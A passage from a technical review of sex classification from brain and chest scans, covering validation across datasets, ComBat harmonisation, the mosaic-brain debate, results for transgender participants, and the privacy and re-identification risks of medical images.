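A model trained on data from one place may rely on cues whose link to sex depends on local circumstances, such as cardiorespiratory fitness in the SHIP data or the reasons doctors X-ray girls' and boys' hands. No study has yet measured how much of the drop in sex classification accuracy comes from such cues.

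### Scores that were too high to begin with

Part of an apparent fall may be a correction, because an external test removes any inflation that repeat images or relatives caused in the internal one. Suppose that a network's true accuracy on strangers is 85%, and that it recognises 60% of the people in its test set from training and labels them all correctly. The internal test will report:

0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 85% = 94%

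If leakage raises a model's measured accuracy from 85% to 94%, its accuracy will fall back to 85% in an external test, even if the new dataset is no harder than the old one. The nine-point fall is then due to leakage rather than dataset shift.

Several of the studies are vulnerable to leakage between training and test data. Sanchis-Segura's team trained and tested within the Human Connectome Project, which includes twins and siblings, and doesn't mention keeping relatives on the same side of the split. Leakage may have raised the team's internal scores, but it can't easily explain why accuracy fell by 14 points with some inputs and 8 with others, since the same relatives were present each time. Sharifian's team used 900 scanning sessions from OASIS3, which includes repeat scans of the same people over the years, and doesn't mention keeping each person's sessions on the same side of the split.

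Ebel's team removed twins and siblings from the American data. Siblings' brains resemble each other, so including them would have made the test sample less varied than its size suggested. It could not have leaked information into training, because the team had trained its classifiers only on Germans.

### Harmonising the scans

Researchers often try to remove scanner differences before training. The most popular method, ComBat, comes from genetics, where laboratories process samples in batches that differ for technical reasons. It treats each measurement y, such as the volume of a region or the brightness of a voxel, as a sum of parts:

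yᵢⱼ = α + βxᵢⱼ + γᵢ + δᵢεᵢⱼ

Here i is the site and j the person. The overall average is α, and βx is the effect of known traits such as age. The site adds a constant γ to every measurement and multiplies the individual variation ε by δ. ComBat estimates these quantities and then removes the site's contribution:

y* = (y − α − βx − γᵢ) / δᵢ + α + βx

Suppose the expected volume of a region is 10.0 ml for a person's age, but it measures 10.9 ml at a site that reads 0.3 ml too high and exaggerates individual differences by a factor of 1.2. The corrected volume is (0.9 − 0.3) / 1.2 + 10.0, or 10.5 ml. ComBat repeats this for every measurement. It also pools information across measurements so a site with few scans doesn't get extreme corrections.

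Classifier developers can't apply the method to a new hospital until it supplies scans, because they need those scans to estimate γ and δ. According to *Effects of MRI scanner manufacturers in classification tasks with deep learning models*, researchers must also rerun the whole procedure whenever they add new scans.

ComBat can also remove differences that come from sex rather than the scanner. Suppose 80% of the people scanned at a new hospital are men, compared with 50% at the old one. With the American means, this alone will make the average TIV about 65 ml higher at the new hospital. ComBat will attribute the 65 ml to the scanner and remove it, unless sex is among the known traits in x. But then the user has to supply the sex of everyone at the new hospital, which is what the classifier is supposed to infer.

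Sharifian and colleagues tested ComBat on their best network, ResNet18. They ran it on the scans from both datasets together, including the test scans, so their result applies only when scans from the new site are already available. When the network was trained on London and tested on OASIS3, accuracy rose from 50% to 61% and the AUC from 0.61 to 0.68. In the opposite direction, balanced accuracy rose from 58% to 63%. These gains are modest. The 61% comes from only about 135 test scans (15% of 900 sessions), so its margin of error is about eight points.

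In the direction from OASIS3 to London, the reported AUC rose from 0.58 to 0.86 after harmonisation with ComBat, but the two figures are probably not comparable. Before harmonisation, the AUC in this direction was identical to the balanced accuracy for all three networks, which happens when someone calculates the AUC from the final labels instead of the scores. With a well-placed cutoff, an AUC of 0.86 would correspond to an accuracy of about 77%. The network achieved only 59%, so the cutoff was again a large part of the problem after ComBat.

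Even the modest gains call for caution, for two reasons. The paper states that the procedure preserved variation related to sex. If the team did this by giving ComBat the recorded sex of the test scans, the corrected images may have contained some of the information the model was supposed to infer. The paper also describes resizing the scans and rescaling their intensities, but not aligning them with a template. The same voxel position could then hold cortex in one person and skull in another, which would make a correction for each position much less meaningful.

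Results for other tasks are mixed as well. *Effects of MRI scanner manufacturers in classification tasks with deep learning models* applied ComBat to whole images to classify four brain disorders and found no noticeable improvement. In the depression study, ComBat lowered men's balanced accuracy from 63% to 53% when sites were mixed and changed almost nothing when they were kept apart. It removed the misleading site cues well, but the data contained little real information about depression.

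*Neuroharmony* aims to avoid a new ComBat run for each unseen scanner by learning to predict the correction. After correction, the new scanners' volumes showed no difference from the harmonised training data at p < 0.001 in almost all regions. This standard is lenient because sizeable differences in a small sample can fail to reach p < 0.001. The test also didn't measure whether any classifier became more accurate.

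### Which images transfer best

The table compares error rates inside and outside the training dataset. The rates for the chest X-rays and for Juglan's network are estimated from the AUC, assuming the best possible cutoff, so the actual rates at a new hospital could be higher.

| Image | Study | Internal error | External error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | Adleberg | 1% | 4% |
| Chest X-ray | Li | 5–7% | 12–14% |
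| Anatomical MRI | Ebel, logistic regression on all scans | 4% | 8% |
| Anatomical MRI | Juglan | 1% | 17–23% |
| Functional MRI | Ryali | 9% | 18% |
| Functional MRI | Weis, best single region | 25% | 34% |

Accuracy falls least on chest X-rays because their main cues, such as the breast shadow and the size of the rib cage, are large and remain visible across hospitals and machines. It falls more on functional MRI, but the error rate there is also higher to begin with. Based on the figure from Lockhart and colleagues, the errors of Ryali's network rose by about the same proportion as those of Ebel's logistic regression.

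Anatomical MRI gives the least consistent results. Juglan's network had ten times as many training scans as Ebel's logistic regression and a far better internal score, yet it made at least twice as many errors on other datasets. UK Biobank's uniform scanners and narrow age range probably explain both the high internal score and the later errors, since they make the internal test easy and don't expose a network to variation during training. Processing may also matter. Ebel's team warped every brain to a template, which removes differences in position and shape that are unrelated to sex. The team's simpler classifier also lost less accuracy than its network in every comparison. The networks that failed completely on OASIS3 had only a few hundred training scans and no reported alignment step.

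Nobody yet knows whether accuracy falls on new datasets for diffusion MRI or hand images. Xin and Chen tested their diffusion MRI networks only within the Human Connectome Project, and nobody has tested Yune's hand-image network at a second hospital.

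## What a classification says about brains and about people

Men and women overlap heavily on most individual measurements of the brain, yet a classifier can correctly identify sex from a brain scan more than 90% of the time. Researchers have argued since 2015 about which of these facts better describes human brains. Because the two are mathematically compatible, much of the argument is about what would count as a "male brain" or a "female brain".

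### How small differences add up

Suppose that researchers take k measurements of each brain, such as the volumes of k regions, and rescale each one so that its standard deviation within each sex is 1. Men score higher by d on every measurement, and the measurements are independent within each sex. If the researchers add up each person's measurements, the men's average total is higher by kd. The variances also add up, so the total has a variance of k and a standard deviation of √k. The effect size for the total is therefore:

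D = kd / √k = d√k

As with a single measurement, the best cutoff has an accuracy of Φ(D/2) if the totals follow bell curves of equal width. The share of one sex's curve that lies under the other's is:

overlap = 2Φ(−D/2)

With a d of 0.3, the curves for men and women on a single measurement overlap by 88%, and a cutoff classifies only 56% of people correctly. Adding up a hundred such measurements gives a D of 3, which reduces the overlap to 13% and raises the accuracy to 93%, even though men and women still overlap by 88% on each measurement.

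Correlation usually weakens this effect, because measurements that rise and fall together partly repeat each other. If every pair has the same correlation ρ within each sex, the variance of the total is k + k(k − 1)ρ, and the combined effect size becomes:

D = d√(k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ))

The table gives the resulting accuracy when d is 0.3.

| Measurements | Independent | Correlation of 0.1 | Correlation of 0.3 |
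|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 56% | 56% |
| 10 | 68% | 63% | 60% |
| 100 | 93% | 68% | 61% |
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | 68% | 61% |

D cannot exceed d/√ρ, however many measurements the researchers add. But correlation can improve accuracy when the sex differences run in opposite directions. Suppose two regions have a correlation of 0.8, and one is larger in men by 0.3 standard deviations while the other is larger in women by the same amount. Subtracting one from the other cancels most of the variation they share, and accuracy is 68%. If the two regions were independent, it would be 58%.

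Faces are a familiar example of small differences adding up. Del Giudice (2022) points out in *Measuring Sex Differences and Similarities* that men and women differ on average in features such as mouth width and forehead height, mostly with a d below 1. No single feature is a reliable guide, but people can tell a man's face from a woman's in photographs more than 95% of the time.

### Brains as mosaics

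Joel, Berman and colleagues (2015), in *Sex beyond the genitalia*, set two conditions for dividing brains into male and female. The features that differ between the sexes must have a male form and a female form with little overlap. Each brain must also be internally consistent, with these features all in the male form or all in the female form. Genitals nearly always meet both conditions.

The team tested these conditions on MRI scans of more than 1,400 people from four datasets. The first condition failed because men and women overlapped extensively on every measure. To test the second, the team took the regions with the largest sex differences in each dataset. In the first sample, of 169 women and 112 men, these were 10 of 116 gray matter regions, with a d of 0.70 to 0.84. For each region, the team called the most extreme third of men's values the "male end", the most extreme third of women's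 values the "female end", and everything between them intermediate.

In this sample, 35% of brains were mixed, with at least one region at each end. Only 6% were consistent, and more than half of those were intermediate in all ten regions. In the other brain datasets, which included measures of cortical thickness and white matter, 23% to 53% of brains were mixed and about 1% to 10% were consistent. The team concluded that most brains are "mosaics" of features, some more common in women, some more common in men and some common in both.

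If the ten regions varied independently within each sex, about 68% of brains would have regions at both ends. If each brain were equally typical in all ten regions, none would. The observed figure, 35%, is about halfway between the two.

Mosaic brains are also easier to classify by sex than consistent ones, if the differences in single regions stay the same. With a d of 0.77 in each region, a classifier using ten independent regions would be right for 89% of people. If the ten regions were perfectly consistent, it would be right for only 65%, because nine of them would add nothing to the first.

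### The replies of 2016

Chekroud, Ward and colleagues (2016), in *Patterns in the human brain mosaic discriminate males from females*, accepted Joel's findings but rejected the two conditions. They pointed out that cats and dogs are distinct categories even though dogs vary enormously and no single physical feature reliably distinguishes them from cats. Using the whole pattern of a brain's measurements, they classified sex with 93% accuracy. They still agreed that there is no strict dichotomy between male and female brains.

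Rosenblatt (2016) also argued for looking at many features together, according to *Do Sex and Gender Have Separate Identities?*, a later review. The approach also worked, although less well, on the mosaic study's own data, where a follow-up analysis classified the brains with 69% to 77% accuracy, according to Mind Hacks' *no male and female brain types* (2017).

Del Giudice and colleagues criticized the consistency test. They applied it to the faces of different primate species, which hardly overlap even on single features. Only 1.1% to 5.1% of the faces counted as consistent, so a low percentage does not show that two groups are alike. Joel answered an early version of this critique in *Response to “Mosaic Brains?”* (2015). She argued that the test depends on whether mixed profiles outnumber consistent ones. None of the primate faces were mixed, so in her view the test had correctly detected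 separate species.

Joel's answer deals with the primates, but a dataset in her own team's paper undermines it. The dataset covered ten strongly gender-stereotyped activities, such as playing video games and watching talk shows, among 263 American students. Of these students, 55% had mixed profiles and 1.2% had consistent ones. Yet the paper describes this as the one behavioural dataset in which people fell into two meaningful categories by sex, because most men had more male-end features and most women had more female-end ones. The test can therefore find a mosaic even where the sexes are easy to separate. Del Giudice (2021) also objects that internal consistency is a matter of degree, whereas Joel treats systems as either consistent or not.

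### From brain to sex and from sex to brain

Joel never denied that a classifier could predict sex from a brain. Her claim was that nobody can do the reverse and predict the particular mosaic of someone's brain from their sex. This is her best argument, and the mathematics supports it. With equal numbers of men and women, the share of the variation in a measurement that sex explains is:

η² = d² / (d² + 4)

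When d is 0.3, sex explains 2.2% of the variation in a measurement. In the example of a hundred independent measurements, someone could use all of them to identify a person's sex 93% of the time, but would learn very little about any one of them from the person's sex alone. *Testing the masculinization hypothesis in a sample of 23,935 human brains* likewise concludes that sex explains a very small part of the variability in brain structure. Overall size is an exception, since sex explains 46% of the variation in total intracranial volume (TIV), which has a d of 1.86.

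Lise Eliot's 2021 review of brain research similarly concludes that, apart from size, sex explains only about 1% of the variation in brain structure, or a d of about 0.2. If that is right, a doctor or teacher would learn little about an individual's brain from the person's sex. But combining a hundred independent measurements, each with a d of 0.2, would classify 84% of people correctly, so the 1% figure is not evidence against accurate classification. The review also attributes most successful classification to brain size, which is hard to reconcile with the accuracy of about 93% that two teams later reached with people matched for TIV.

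*Do Sex and Gender Have Separate Identities?* reports that Williams and colleagues object to the review because many of the studies it covered were small and adjusted poorly for brain size. In their own analysis of 40,028 people, they found sex differences in several structural measures after correcting for brain and body size.

### Why accuracy is a poor measure of difference

In *Beyond “sex prediction”* (2022), Sanchis-Segura, Aguirre and colleagues argue that classifying people and estimating how much two groups differ are separate tasks. Accuracy depends on the classifier and its training as well as on the brains. Ebel's logistic regression improved from 86% to 95.8% with more scans, although the difference between the groups' brains had not grown. Accuracy also cannot exceed 100%, so doubling D from 4, which already gives 98%, can add at most two percentage points.

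Researchers could report D itself instead, but it can also mislead. In a small sample, some measurements differ between the sexes by chance, and D adds up these differences. By the correction formula in Del Giudice's chapter, 100 measurements of each person in a sample of 200 men and 200 women would give a D of about 1.2 even if the sexes did not differ. A test on held-out people guards against this. Critics have also objected that researchers can inflate D by adding irrelevant variables, and Del Giudice agrees that D is meaningful only for a coherent, theoretically justified set of variables.

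When Sanchis-Segura's team estimated the combined sex difference in gray matter volume directly, it was "large" before adjustment for TIV and "small" afterwards. Another result suggests a larger difference between brains of equal size. Ebel's team found 92.7% accuracy among people with matched TIVs, which implies a D of about 2.9. Held-out accuracy can understate how separable two groups are, because a classifier may miss useful patterns, but it cannot consistently overstate it unless there is leakage or confounding.

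The team's other main finding is more damaging to the idea of two kinds of brain. Using clustering, which groups brains by similarity, and a further test of similarity, the team found that the sex differences did not come from two typical profiles, one for each sex. Cats and dogs are different in this respect, because unlabelled measurements of them would probably fall into two obvious groups. A classifier is trained with labels to find the combination of measurements that best separates men from women, but that combination need not be the main way in which brains differ.

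A classifier's score places every brain on a line from "male" to "female", but researchers can draw such a line between any two groups that differ, so the score doesn't necessarily measure a general property of the person. *Robust but independent sex differences in human brain function, structure, and behavior* found that people with sex-typical brain activity were hardly more likely than others to have sex-typical brain structure or behaviour. A "female" score for a man's scan is therefore weak evidence of how he thinks or behaves.

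### Transgender participants

Some classifiers trained on cisgender people have been less accurate for transgender people, but findings differ on the size and cause of the gap.

Flint, Förster and colleagues (2020), in *Biological sex classification with structural MRI data shows increased misclassification in transgender women*, trained a support vector machine on gray matter maps of cisgender adults without psychiatric disorders. It labelled 95% of 351 held-out people correctly, and 93% of 1,404 patients with depression. Among 26 transgender women, whose recorded sex was male, it labelled only 16 (61.5%) as male. The abstract gives 56%, which does not match the counts in the paper. Depression is unlikely to explain the lower figure for transgender women, because the classifier was nearly as accurate for patients with depression as for the held-out group.

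The gap is smaller when the comparison is with men alone. The classifier was right about 131 of the 148 held-out men (88.5%) and 202 of the 203 women. The AUC for the transgender women was also 0.95, presumably measured against cisgender women. If the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width, a cutoff chosen for these two groups would have separated them with about 88% accuracy. Most of the transgender women therefore still had more "male" scores than most cisgender women.

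Hormone treatment may explain much of the remaining gap. The classifier labelled 7 of the 8 untreated transgender women as male, about the same rate as for cisgender men, but only 9 of the 18 who were taking hormones. The treated women also had smaller volumes in the insula and putamen, which the team examined separately. However, the comparison is between different women, not the same women before and after treatment. With such small groups, the difference between 7 of 8 and 9 of 18 could also be due to chance (p ≈ 0.10).

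Flint's team concluded that transgender women's brain structure matches neither their recorded sex nor their gender identity, and that being transgender has a biological basis. The classifier results do not support conclusions this strong. The classifier labelled half of the treated women male and half female, which could reflect the treatment, and the untreated women's results were ordinary. The untreated women had larger putamen volumes than both cisgender men and cisgender women, so their volumes did not fall between those of the two groups.

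Baldinger-Melich and colleagues (2020) studied both transgender men and transgender women and found a smaller gap. Wiersch and colleagues give the accuracy as 76.2% for transgender people and 82.6% for cisgender people, a difference that was not significant.

Wiersch's team then tested 112 transgender people from two cities. The table shows Flint's results alongside those from the classifier that Wiersch's team had trained on men and women matched for total intracranial volume (TIV).

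| Sample | Transgender participants | Taking hormones | Accuracy, transgender | Accuracy, cisgender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flint, Münster | 26 women | 18 | 61.5% | 94% |
| Wiersch, Aachen | 33 women, 33 men | 31 | 90.9% | 91.8% |
| Wiersch, Barcelona | 29 men, 17 women | Not known | 93.5% | 92.7% |

(The paper's text gives 90.01% for the transgender participants in Aachen, but the other figures imply 60 of 66, or 90.9%.)

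The contrast is sharpest for transgender women. Wiersch's classifier labelled all 50 as male, including 16 in Aachen who were taking hormones. Hormones alone therefore can't easily explain Flint's result, unless the treatments differed in length or dose. All nine of the classifier's mistakes on transgender participants involved transgender men, but it was about as accurate for them (85%) as for cisgender women (87%).

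Flint's paper describes no control for brain size, so Wiersch and colleagues suspect that size bias explains its result. To test this, researchers would need to compare the total intracranial volumes of the transgender women in Münster with those of cisgender men, and run the matched classifier on the women's scans. Wiersch's team also mentions other possible reasons, including differences in age and in what the two classifiers had learned.

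A classifier can be highly accurate for transgender people even if their brains differ from those of cisgender people with the same recorded sex, because it uses whatever separates its training groups and can ignore other differences. For example, *Inter-Network Brain Functional Connectivity in Adolescents Assigned Female at Birth Who Experience Gender Dysphoria* reports that these adolescents, none of whom had taken puberty blockers or hormones, differed in connectivity from both cisgender girls and cisgender boys. This was a difference between groups, so it would not identify an individual.

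### Children's answers about gender

Metoki, Chauvin and colleagues (2025), in *Brain functional connectivity, but not neuroanatomy*, studied gender as a matter of degree in 3,129 American children from the ABCD study. The children were scanned at age 9 or 10 and, a year later, answered four questions on a five-point scale about how much they felt like a boy or a girl, how content they were with their recorded sex and how they expressed their gender.

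The team called a child "aligned" only if the child gave the highest possible score on every question. By this standard, 1,116 children were "unaligned", including 46% of the girls and 25% of the boys. A girl who felt "mostly" like a girl would count as unaligned, so the word does not mean transgender.

The researchers trained classifiers on aligned children, then tested them on other aligned children and on the unaligned ones.

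| Input | Accuracy, aligned | Accuracy, unaligned |
|---|---|---|
| Functional connectivity | 85% | 78% |
| Cortical thickness | 76% | 72% |
| Cortical volume | 70% | 70% |

Only the drop for connectivity was statistically significant. Judging by the paper's other figures, it came entirely from the girls, for whom accuracy fell from 87% to 74%, while accuracy for boys barely changed (83% and 84%). The team removed the effects of pubertal stage and head movement from the data, so a simple difference in either is unlikely to explain the drop.

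The link between connectivity and gender was weak and ran in opposite directions in the two sexes. Girls with more typically female connectivity reported slightly more alignment (a correlation of 0.18), but boys with more typically male connectivity reported slightly less (−0.11). The team suggests that boys may feel more pressure to give conforming answers, in which case the questionnaire does not measure the same thing in both sexes.

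When Metoki's team tried to predict the children's alignment scores directly, every model did worse than guessing the average. An earlier study of the same cohort had reported some success with parents' answers, but Metoki's team could not reproduce it, even with that study's code. The two teams had used different maps of brain regions and different rules for excluding scans. The children's answers also varied little, so a weak relationship would have been hard to detect.

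### People with intersex variations

Estimates of how many people are intersex depend on the definition. *Genetic-gonadal-genitals sex (3G-sex) and the misconception of brain and gender* (Joel, 2012) gives about 1%, counting anyone whose chromosomes, gonads or genitals are intermediate or do not all match. Del Giudice prefers to count only people whose chromosomes and bodily sex do not match or whose bodies cannot be classified clearly as male or female, and puts the figure below 0.02%.

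Nobody appears to have tested a brain-scan classifier on people with intersex variations. Large datasets contain few of them and rarely identify them, and Flint's team screened its transgender participants for chromosomal variations such as Klinefelter syndrome. The closest evidence comes from hand X-rays, where Yune's network matched the recorded sex of 25 of 33 patients with atypical sexual development (76%), excluding transgender patients. Bones and brains may respond differently to hormones, so this result doesn't show how a brain classifier would perform. A doctor may also have had to choose between two imperfect labels for some of these patients, so it is unclear what a correct answer would be.

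### Why a mismatch does not reveal gender identity

Suppose a hospital runs a classifier on 10,000 patients, 1% of whom are transgender, and lists everyone whose result disagrees with their recorded sex, which is the sex assigned at birth. Suppose the classifier disagrees with the record for 38.5% of transgender patients, as in Flint's study, and for 5% of cisgender patients. The list will contain about 39 transgender people and 495 cisgender people, so about 93% of the people on it will be cisgender. It will omit about 61 of the 100 transgender patients.

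If the list were made with Wiersch's matched classifier, it would not help identify transgender patients. That classifier disagreed with the recorded sex of 9 of 112 transgender people and 7 of 90 cisgender people, or about 8% of each group. About 1% of the people on the list would therefore be transgender, the same as among all the patients.

A mismatch between predicted and recorded sex can have many causes, such as an unusual head size, a scanner that was not in the training data or a mistake in the records. The classifiers learned only from labels of recorded sex, so they do not predict gender identity and have no category for people who are neither men nor women. A correct result is riskier for a transgender patient than a wrong one, because it can reveal the sex recorded at birth to someone who knows the patient only by their current gender.

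## What inferred sex means for the privacy of scans

Hospitals and research groups usually remove names and record numbers before they share scans, but often leave the patient's sex in place. A medical image is normally shared as a DICOM file, which combines the picture with a header of text fields. By default, cleaning the header blanks the sex field and deletes the age, as the *De-Identification Handbook* explains, but an option keeps both. NEMA's *DICOM PS3.15 2026c* (2026) includes the option because some analyses need a patient's physical characteristics. The Cancer Imaging Archive (TCIA), a large public collection, uses this option, according to its *Private Tag Disposition Table*. The NIH chest X-ray collection also lists each patient's age and sex.

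Inferring sex from a scan reveals something new to an outsider only if the data holder withheld the sex field or if the field and the image disagree. Blanking the field leaves evidence of sex in the image. NEMA's *DICOM PS3.15 2022a* (2022) notes that the basic de-identification procedure does not change the pixels unless the user chooses further options.

### Learning a fact and learning a name

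Inferring a patient's sex is an example of attribute inference. Re-identification means finding out who the patient is, and it requires something to compare the scan with, such as a photograph or another scan with a name attached.

*Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues, 2026) measures both risks for the embeddings that pretrained models produce, which some researchers share instead of the scans. The team used two collections of repeat brain scans, OASIS-2 (150 people) and MIRIAD (69 people). To test linkage, they checked whether each scan's closest match among the other scans came from the same person. To test attribute inference, they trained a classifier on some people's embeddings and used it to infer the sex of others. The table shows three of the five models.

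| Model | Right person, OASIS-2 | Right sex, OASIS-2 | Right person, MIRIAD | Right sex, MIRIAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnatCL | 92% | 68% | 99% | 69% |
| Brain-MRI-SSL | 58% | 91% | 97% | 95% |
| SAM-Med3D | 14% | 86% | 78% | 89% |

The figures for sex are balanced accuracies. AnatCL's embeddings were the easiest of the three to link to a person and the worst for inferring sex, so a data holder who has dealt with one risk can't assume the other is gone. The classifiers were trained and tested on scans from the same collection, so an attacker who had to train on scans from elsewhere might do worse.

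### How much a guess narrows the search

Suppose someone has an unnamed scan and wants to know whose it is. With equal numbers of men and women, learning the patient's sex for certain provides one bit of information, which halves the pool of candidates. A guess that is right with probability p for both sexes provides less:

I = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

For a 95% accurate guess, I is 1 − 0.070 − 0.216, or about 0.71 bits. For a 65% accurate guess, it is 1 − 0.404 − 0.530, or about 0.07 bits. The drop is steep because a 65% accurate guess is wrong so often that it barely changes the odds.

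Suppose the searcher knows the patient's age in years and knows that the patient lives in a district of 10,000 people. If one resident in 80 is that age, 125 candidates remain. Each extra bit of information halves the effective number of candidates, so I bits divide it by 2^I.

| What the searcher knows | Effective number of candidates |
|---|---|
| District | 10,000 |
| District and age | 125 |
| District, age and a 65% accurate guess at sex | 119 |
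| District, age and a 95% accurate guess at sex | 76 |
| District, age and certain knowledge of sex | 62 or 63 |

Age helps identify a patient far more than sex can, since it provides 6.3 bits of information and sex provides at most one. Inferring sex also doesn't rule anyone out, because the inference can be wrong. If it is 95% accurate, each candidate of the inferred sex has about a 1.5% chance of being the patient, up from 0.8%, and each of the others has about a 0.08% chance.

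Sex is most useful for identifying the person in a scan when few candidates remain. If only one man and one woman are left, a 95% accurate guess of sex picks the right person 95% of the time. Datasets with many attributes can quickly narrow a search that far. *Pseudonymisation of neuroimages and data protection* cites an estimate that 15 demographic attributes are enough to re-identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset.

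### Matching chest X-rays

Someone trying to identify a patient can compare the patient's image directly with other images, which gives much more information than the one bit from inferred sex. In *Deep learning-based patient re-identification* (2022), Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues trained a model to tell whether two chest X-rays came from the same person. The model passes the two images through identical copies of one network and compares the results. The team used the NIH collection, and no patient's images appeared in both the training and test sets. On 100,000 test pairs, half of them from the same person, the AUC was 0.994 and the accuracy 95.6%. One version of the network still recognised 86% of matching pairs taken 12 years apart.

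Someone with a single named X-ray would want to search a whole collection, and 95.6% accuracy is too low for that. The network wrongly matched 1.8% of pairs from different people. In a search of all 112,120 NIH images, that rate would produce about 2,000 false matches, alongside three or four real ones for a typical patient. A second network, which ranked images by similarity, was much more dangerous. Its top-ranked image came from the right patient for 99.6% of the test images, and for 94% and 88% in two outside collections it had not been trained on.

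In all of these tests, both images came from the same collection. Packhäuser and colleagues discuss following a patient from one dataset to another but did not try it. Matching within a collection may be easier because a hospital's machines and processing leave traces in its images, and the team suspects that these traces helped. Bajar and colleagues describe a similar dispute over later work, in which Nebbia and colleagues reported in 2025 that general medical models could retrieve patients from chest X-rays and eye images, and a 2026 reply by Engelmann and colleagues attributed such results to near-identical images.

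There is now evidence that brain scans of the same person can be matched across datasets. In *Cross-Dataset Linkage of Brain MRI using Image Similarity Measures*, Sharma, Pölönen and colleagues (2026) compared scans of 227 people from two phases of a large American Alzheimer's study, mostly taken two or three years apart and with different scanners. They removed everything but the brain from each scan, aligned the scans with standard software and measured how similar each pair was. Two of their similarity measures separated same-person pairs from the rest without error, and the method needed no training. Both phases belong to one study, though, and 227 people is a small pool. A false-match rate too low to show up here could still produce many false matches among millions of scans.

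Separating a patient's images from their written reports may not protect privacy either. Tayebi Arasteh, Lotfinia and colleagues (2026) warn in *Cross-modal linkage risk in clinical vision-language models* that models trained on X-rays paired with reports can preserve the link between the two, even when a hospital shares only the images.

Anyone who matches a scan to a record learns everything attached to that record, such as a diagnosis. Sex would usually be a minor part of the lost privacy.

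### Faces rebuilt from head scans

A head MRI records the surface of the face, and free software can turn that surface into a portrait. Schwarz, Kremers and colleagues (2019), in *Identification of Anonymous MRI Research Participants with Face-Recognition Software*, photographed 84 volunteers who had recently had a scan. They rebuilt each face from the MRI, made ten portraits under varied lighting and gave them to Microsoft's face-recognition service as the set of possible matches. Then they submitted five photographs of each volunteer. The service ranked the right scan first for 70 of the 84 people (83%) and in the top five for 80 (95%).

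Prakaashana, Savvides and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Potential Risk of Re‐identification of Imaging Research Participants*, put the best match rate with Microsoft's service even higher, at 98%. Microsoft has since restricted access to the service, so the team tried free programs on 182 people, and the best one matched 58–59% of them. *Facial feature removal in magnetic resonance imaging scans* gives match rates of up to 78–83% for CT and 42% for PET, which records a radioactive tracer.

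In all these MRI experiments, the right scan was certain to be among a few dozen or a few hundred candidates. Someone who knows that a neighbour took part in a study and wants to find the neighbour's record is in a similar position. Starting from an unknown scan and searching the whole population is much harder, as *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop* points out. *An expert consensus on identification likelihood in NeuroImaging data* (Pernet, Arvaneh and colleagues, 2026) cites a simulation by Jwa and colleagues that used scans from which software had already removed the face. The match rate fell from 9.6% with 157 candidates to 0.8% with 6,500 and 0.03% with 865,000.

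These figures also allow a rough estimate of how much inferred sex would help a face search. If the trend between the first two holds, using sex to halve a pool of 6,500 candidates would raise the match rate from 0.8% to about 1.3%. The real gain would be smaller, because the remaining candidates would all be the same sex and so look more alike.

Pernet and colleagues asked a panel of brain imaging researchers to rate 34 types of data. The panel classed only one, raw structural MRI or CT with the face intact, as identifiable. Its main argument is that no large public database links brain scans to names, so even a highly distinctive brain can't be matched to a person. That is convincing for now, but the argument would fail if such a database leaked. Many of the panel's members also depend on shared data. The ratings didn't cover attribute inference. The panel gave tables of regional brain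 volumes the lowest possible score for re-identification, yet such tables can reveal a person's sex.

Simkó (2026) goes much further in *MirrorNet*, calling a de-identified scan "in effect, a photograph of the patient". The claim rests on a network that produces a likeness of the patient from a scan, with an average error of 0.163 in the part of the picture that shows identity. This is much weaker evidence than Schwarz's match rates, because an average error does not measure how often someone could pick the right person from a crowd.

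### Who could be harmed

Most people do not keep their sex secret. Transgender people have the most to lose if a classifier outs them to an employer, a relative or, in some countries, a hostile state.

The danger depends on what the sex field in a patient's record holds. If it holds the sex assigned at birth, a mismatch with the image is usually a classifier error. But many patients have their records changed to match their gender. Suppose 100 of a hospital's 10,000 patients are transgender, all 100 have had their records changed, and the classifier infers birth sex equally well for everyone. The table shows which patients it would flag as mismatched.

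| Accuracy | Transgender patients flagged | Other patients flagged | Share of flagged patients who are transgender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 65 | 3,465 | 2% |
| 95% | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 99% | 99 | 99 | 50% |

Adult chest X-rays come closest to the last row, at least at hospitals similar to the one that supplied the training data. The assumption of equal accuracy is doubtful for these X-rays because hormones and surgery change the breast shadow. False rumours could also harm the other patients on the list.

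A search aimed at one person is more dangerous than a search of a whole database. If a colleague already thinks there is a 50% chance that someone is transgender, a mismatch between the person's recorded sex and the result from a 95% accurate classifier raises that chance to 95%.

People with intersex variations face a similar risk, and some have told nobody about their variation. The sex predicted by Yune's hand X-ray network differed from the recorded sex more often for patients with atypical sexual development than for others. But a mismatch is still poor evidence that any one person has an intersex variation, because these variations are rare.

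The attacks described above were all experiments on volunteers or research datasets, and none of the papers reports a real case in which someone used a scan to expose a patient's sex or identity. The lack of reports is weak evidence that this has never happened, since victims would seldom find out. Packhäuser and colleagues recount that in 2017 Google cancelled the publication of 100,000 chest X-rays two days before it was due, after the NIH warned that they still contained personal information.

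### The law in late 2026

In the United States, the privacy rule under HIPAA, a federal health law, binds health care providers, insurers and their contractors. Its "Safe Harbor" method treats data as de-identified once the holder has removed 18 kinds of identifier and has no actual knowledge that the rest could identify someone. The list includes names, most geographic units smaller than a state, dates more precise than a year, ages over 89, biometric identifiers such as fingerprints, and "full-face photographs and any comparable images". It does not include sex, so the Cancer Imaging Archive can follow Safe Harbor and still publish patients' sex. A holder following Safe Harbor could not release the district in the example above, because any area smaller than a state must contain more than 20,000 people to be released.

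Whether a head scan is a "comparable image" is disputed. *Toward AI-Ready Medical Imaging Data* (2025) treats removing the face as critical for any scan that could show it. HIPAA offers a second route, in which an expert certifies that the risk of identification is very small.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identified or identifiable person. A scan linked to a patient is health data, which Article 9 bars organisations from processing unless an exception applies, such as medical care, explicit consent or research with safeguards. Article 9 also covers biometric data when someone uses them to identify a person uniquely. Treating scans as biometric data in law, as Simkó wants, would add little for an identifiable patient, because health data already have the same protection. Sex by itself is ordinary personal data, but a mismatch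 between inferred and recorded sex that reveals a gender transition may well be sensitive, since the EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that Article 9 covers data that indirectly reveal a protected fact.

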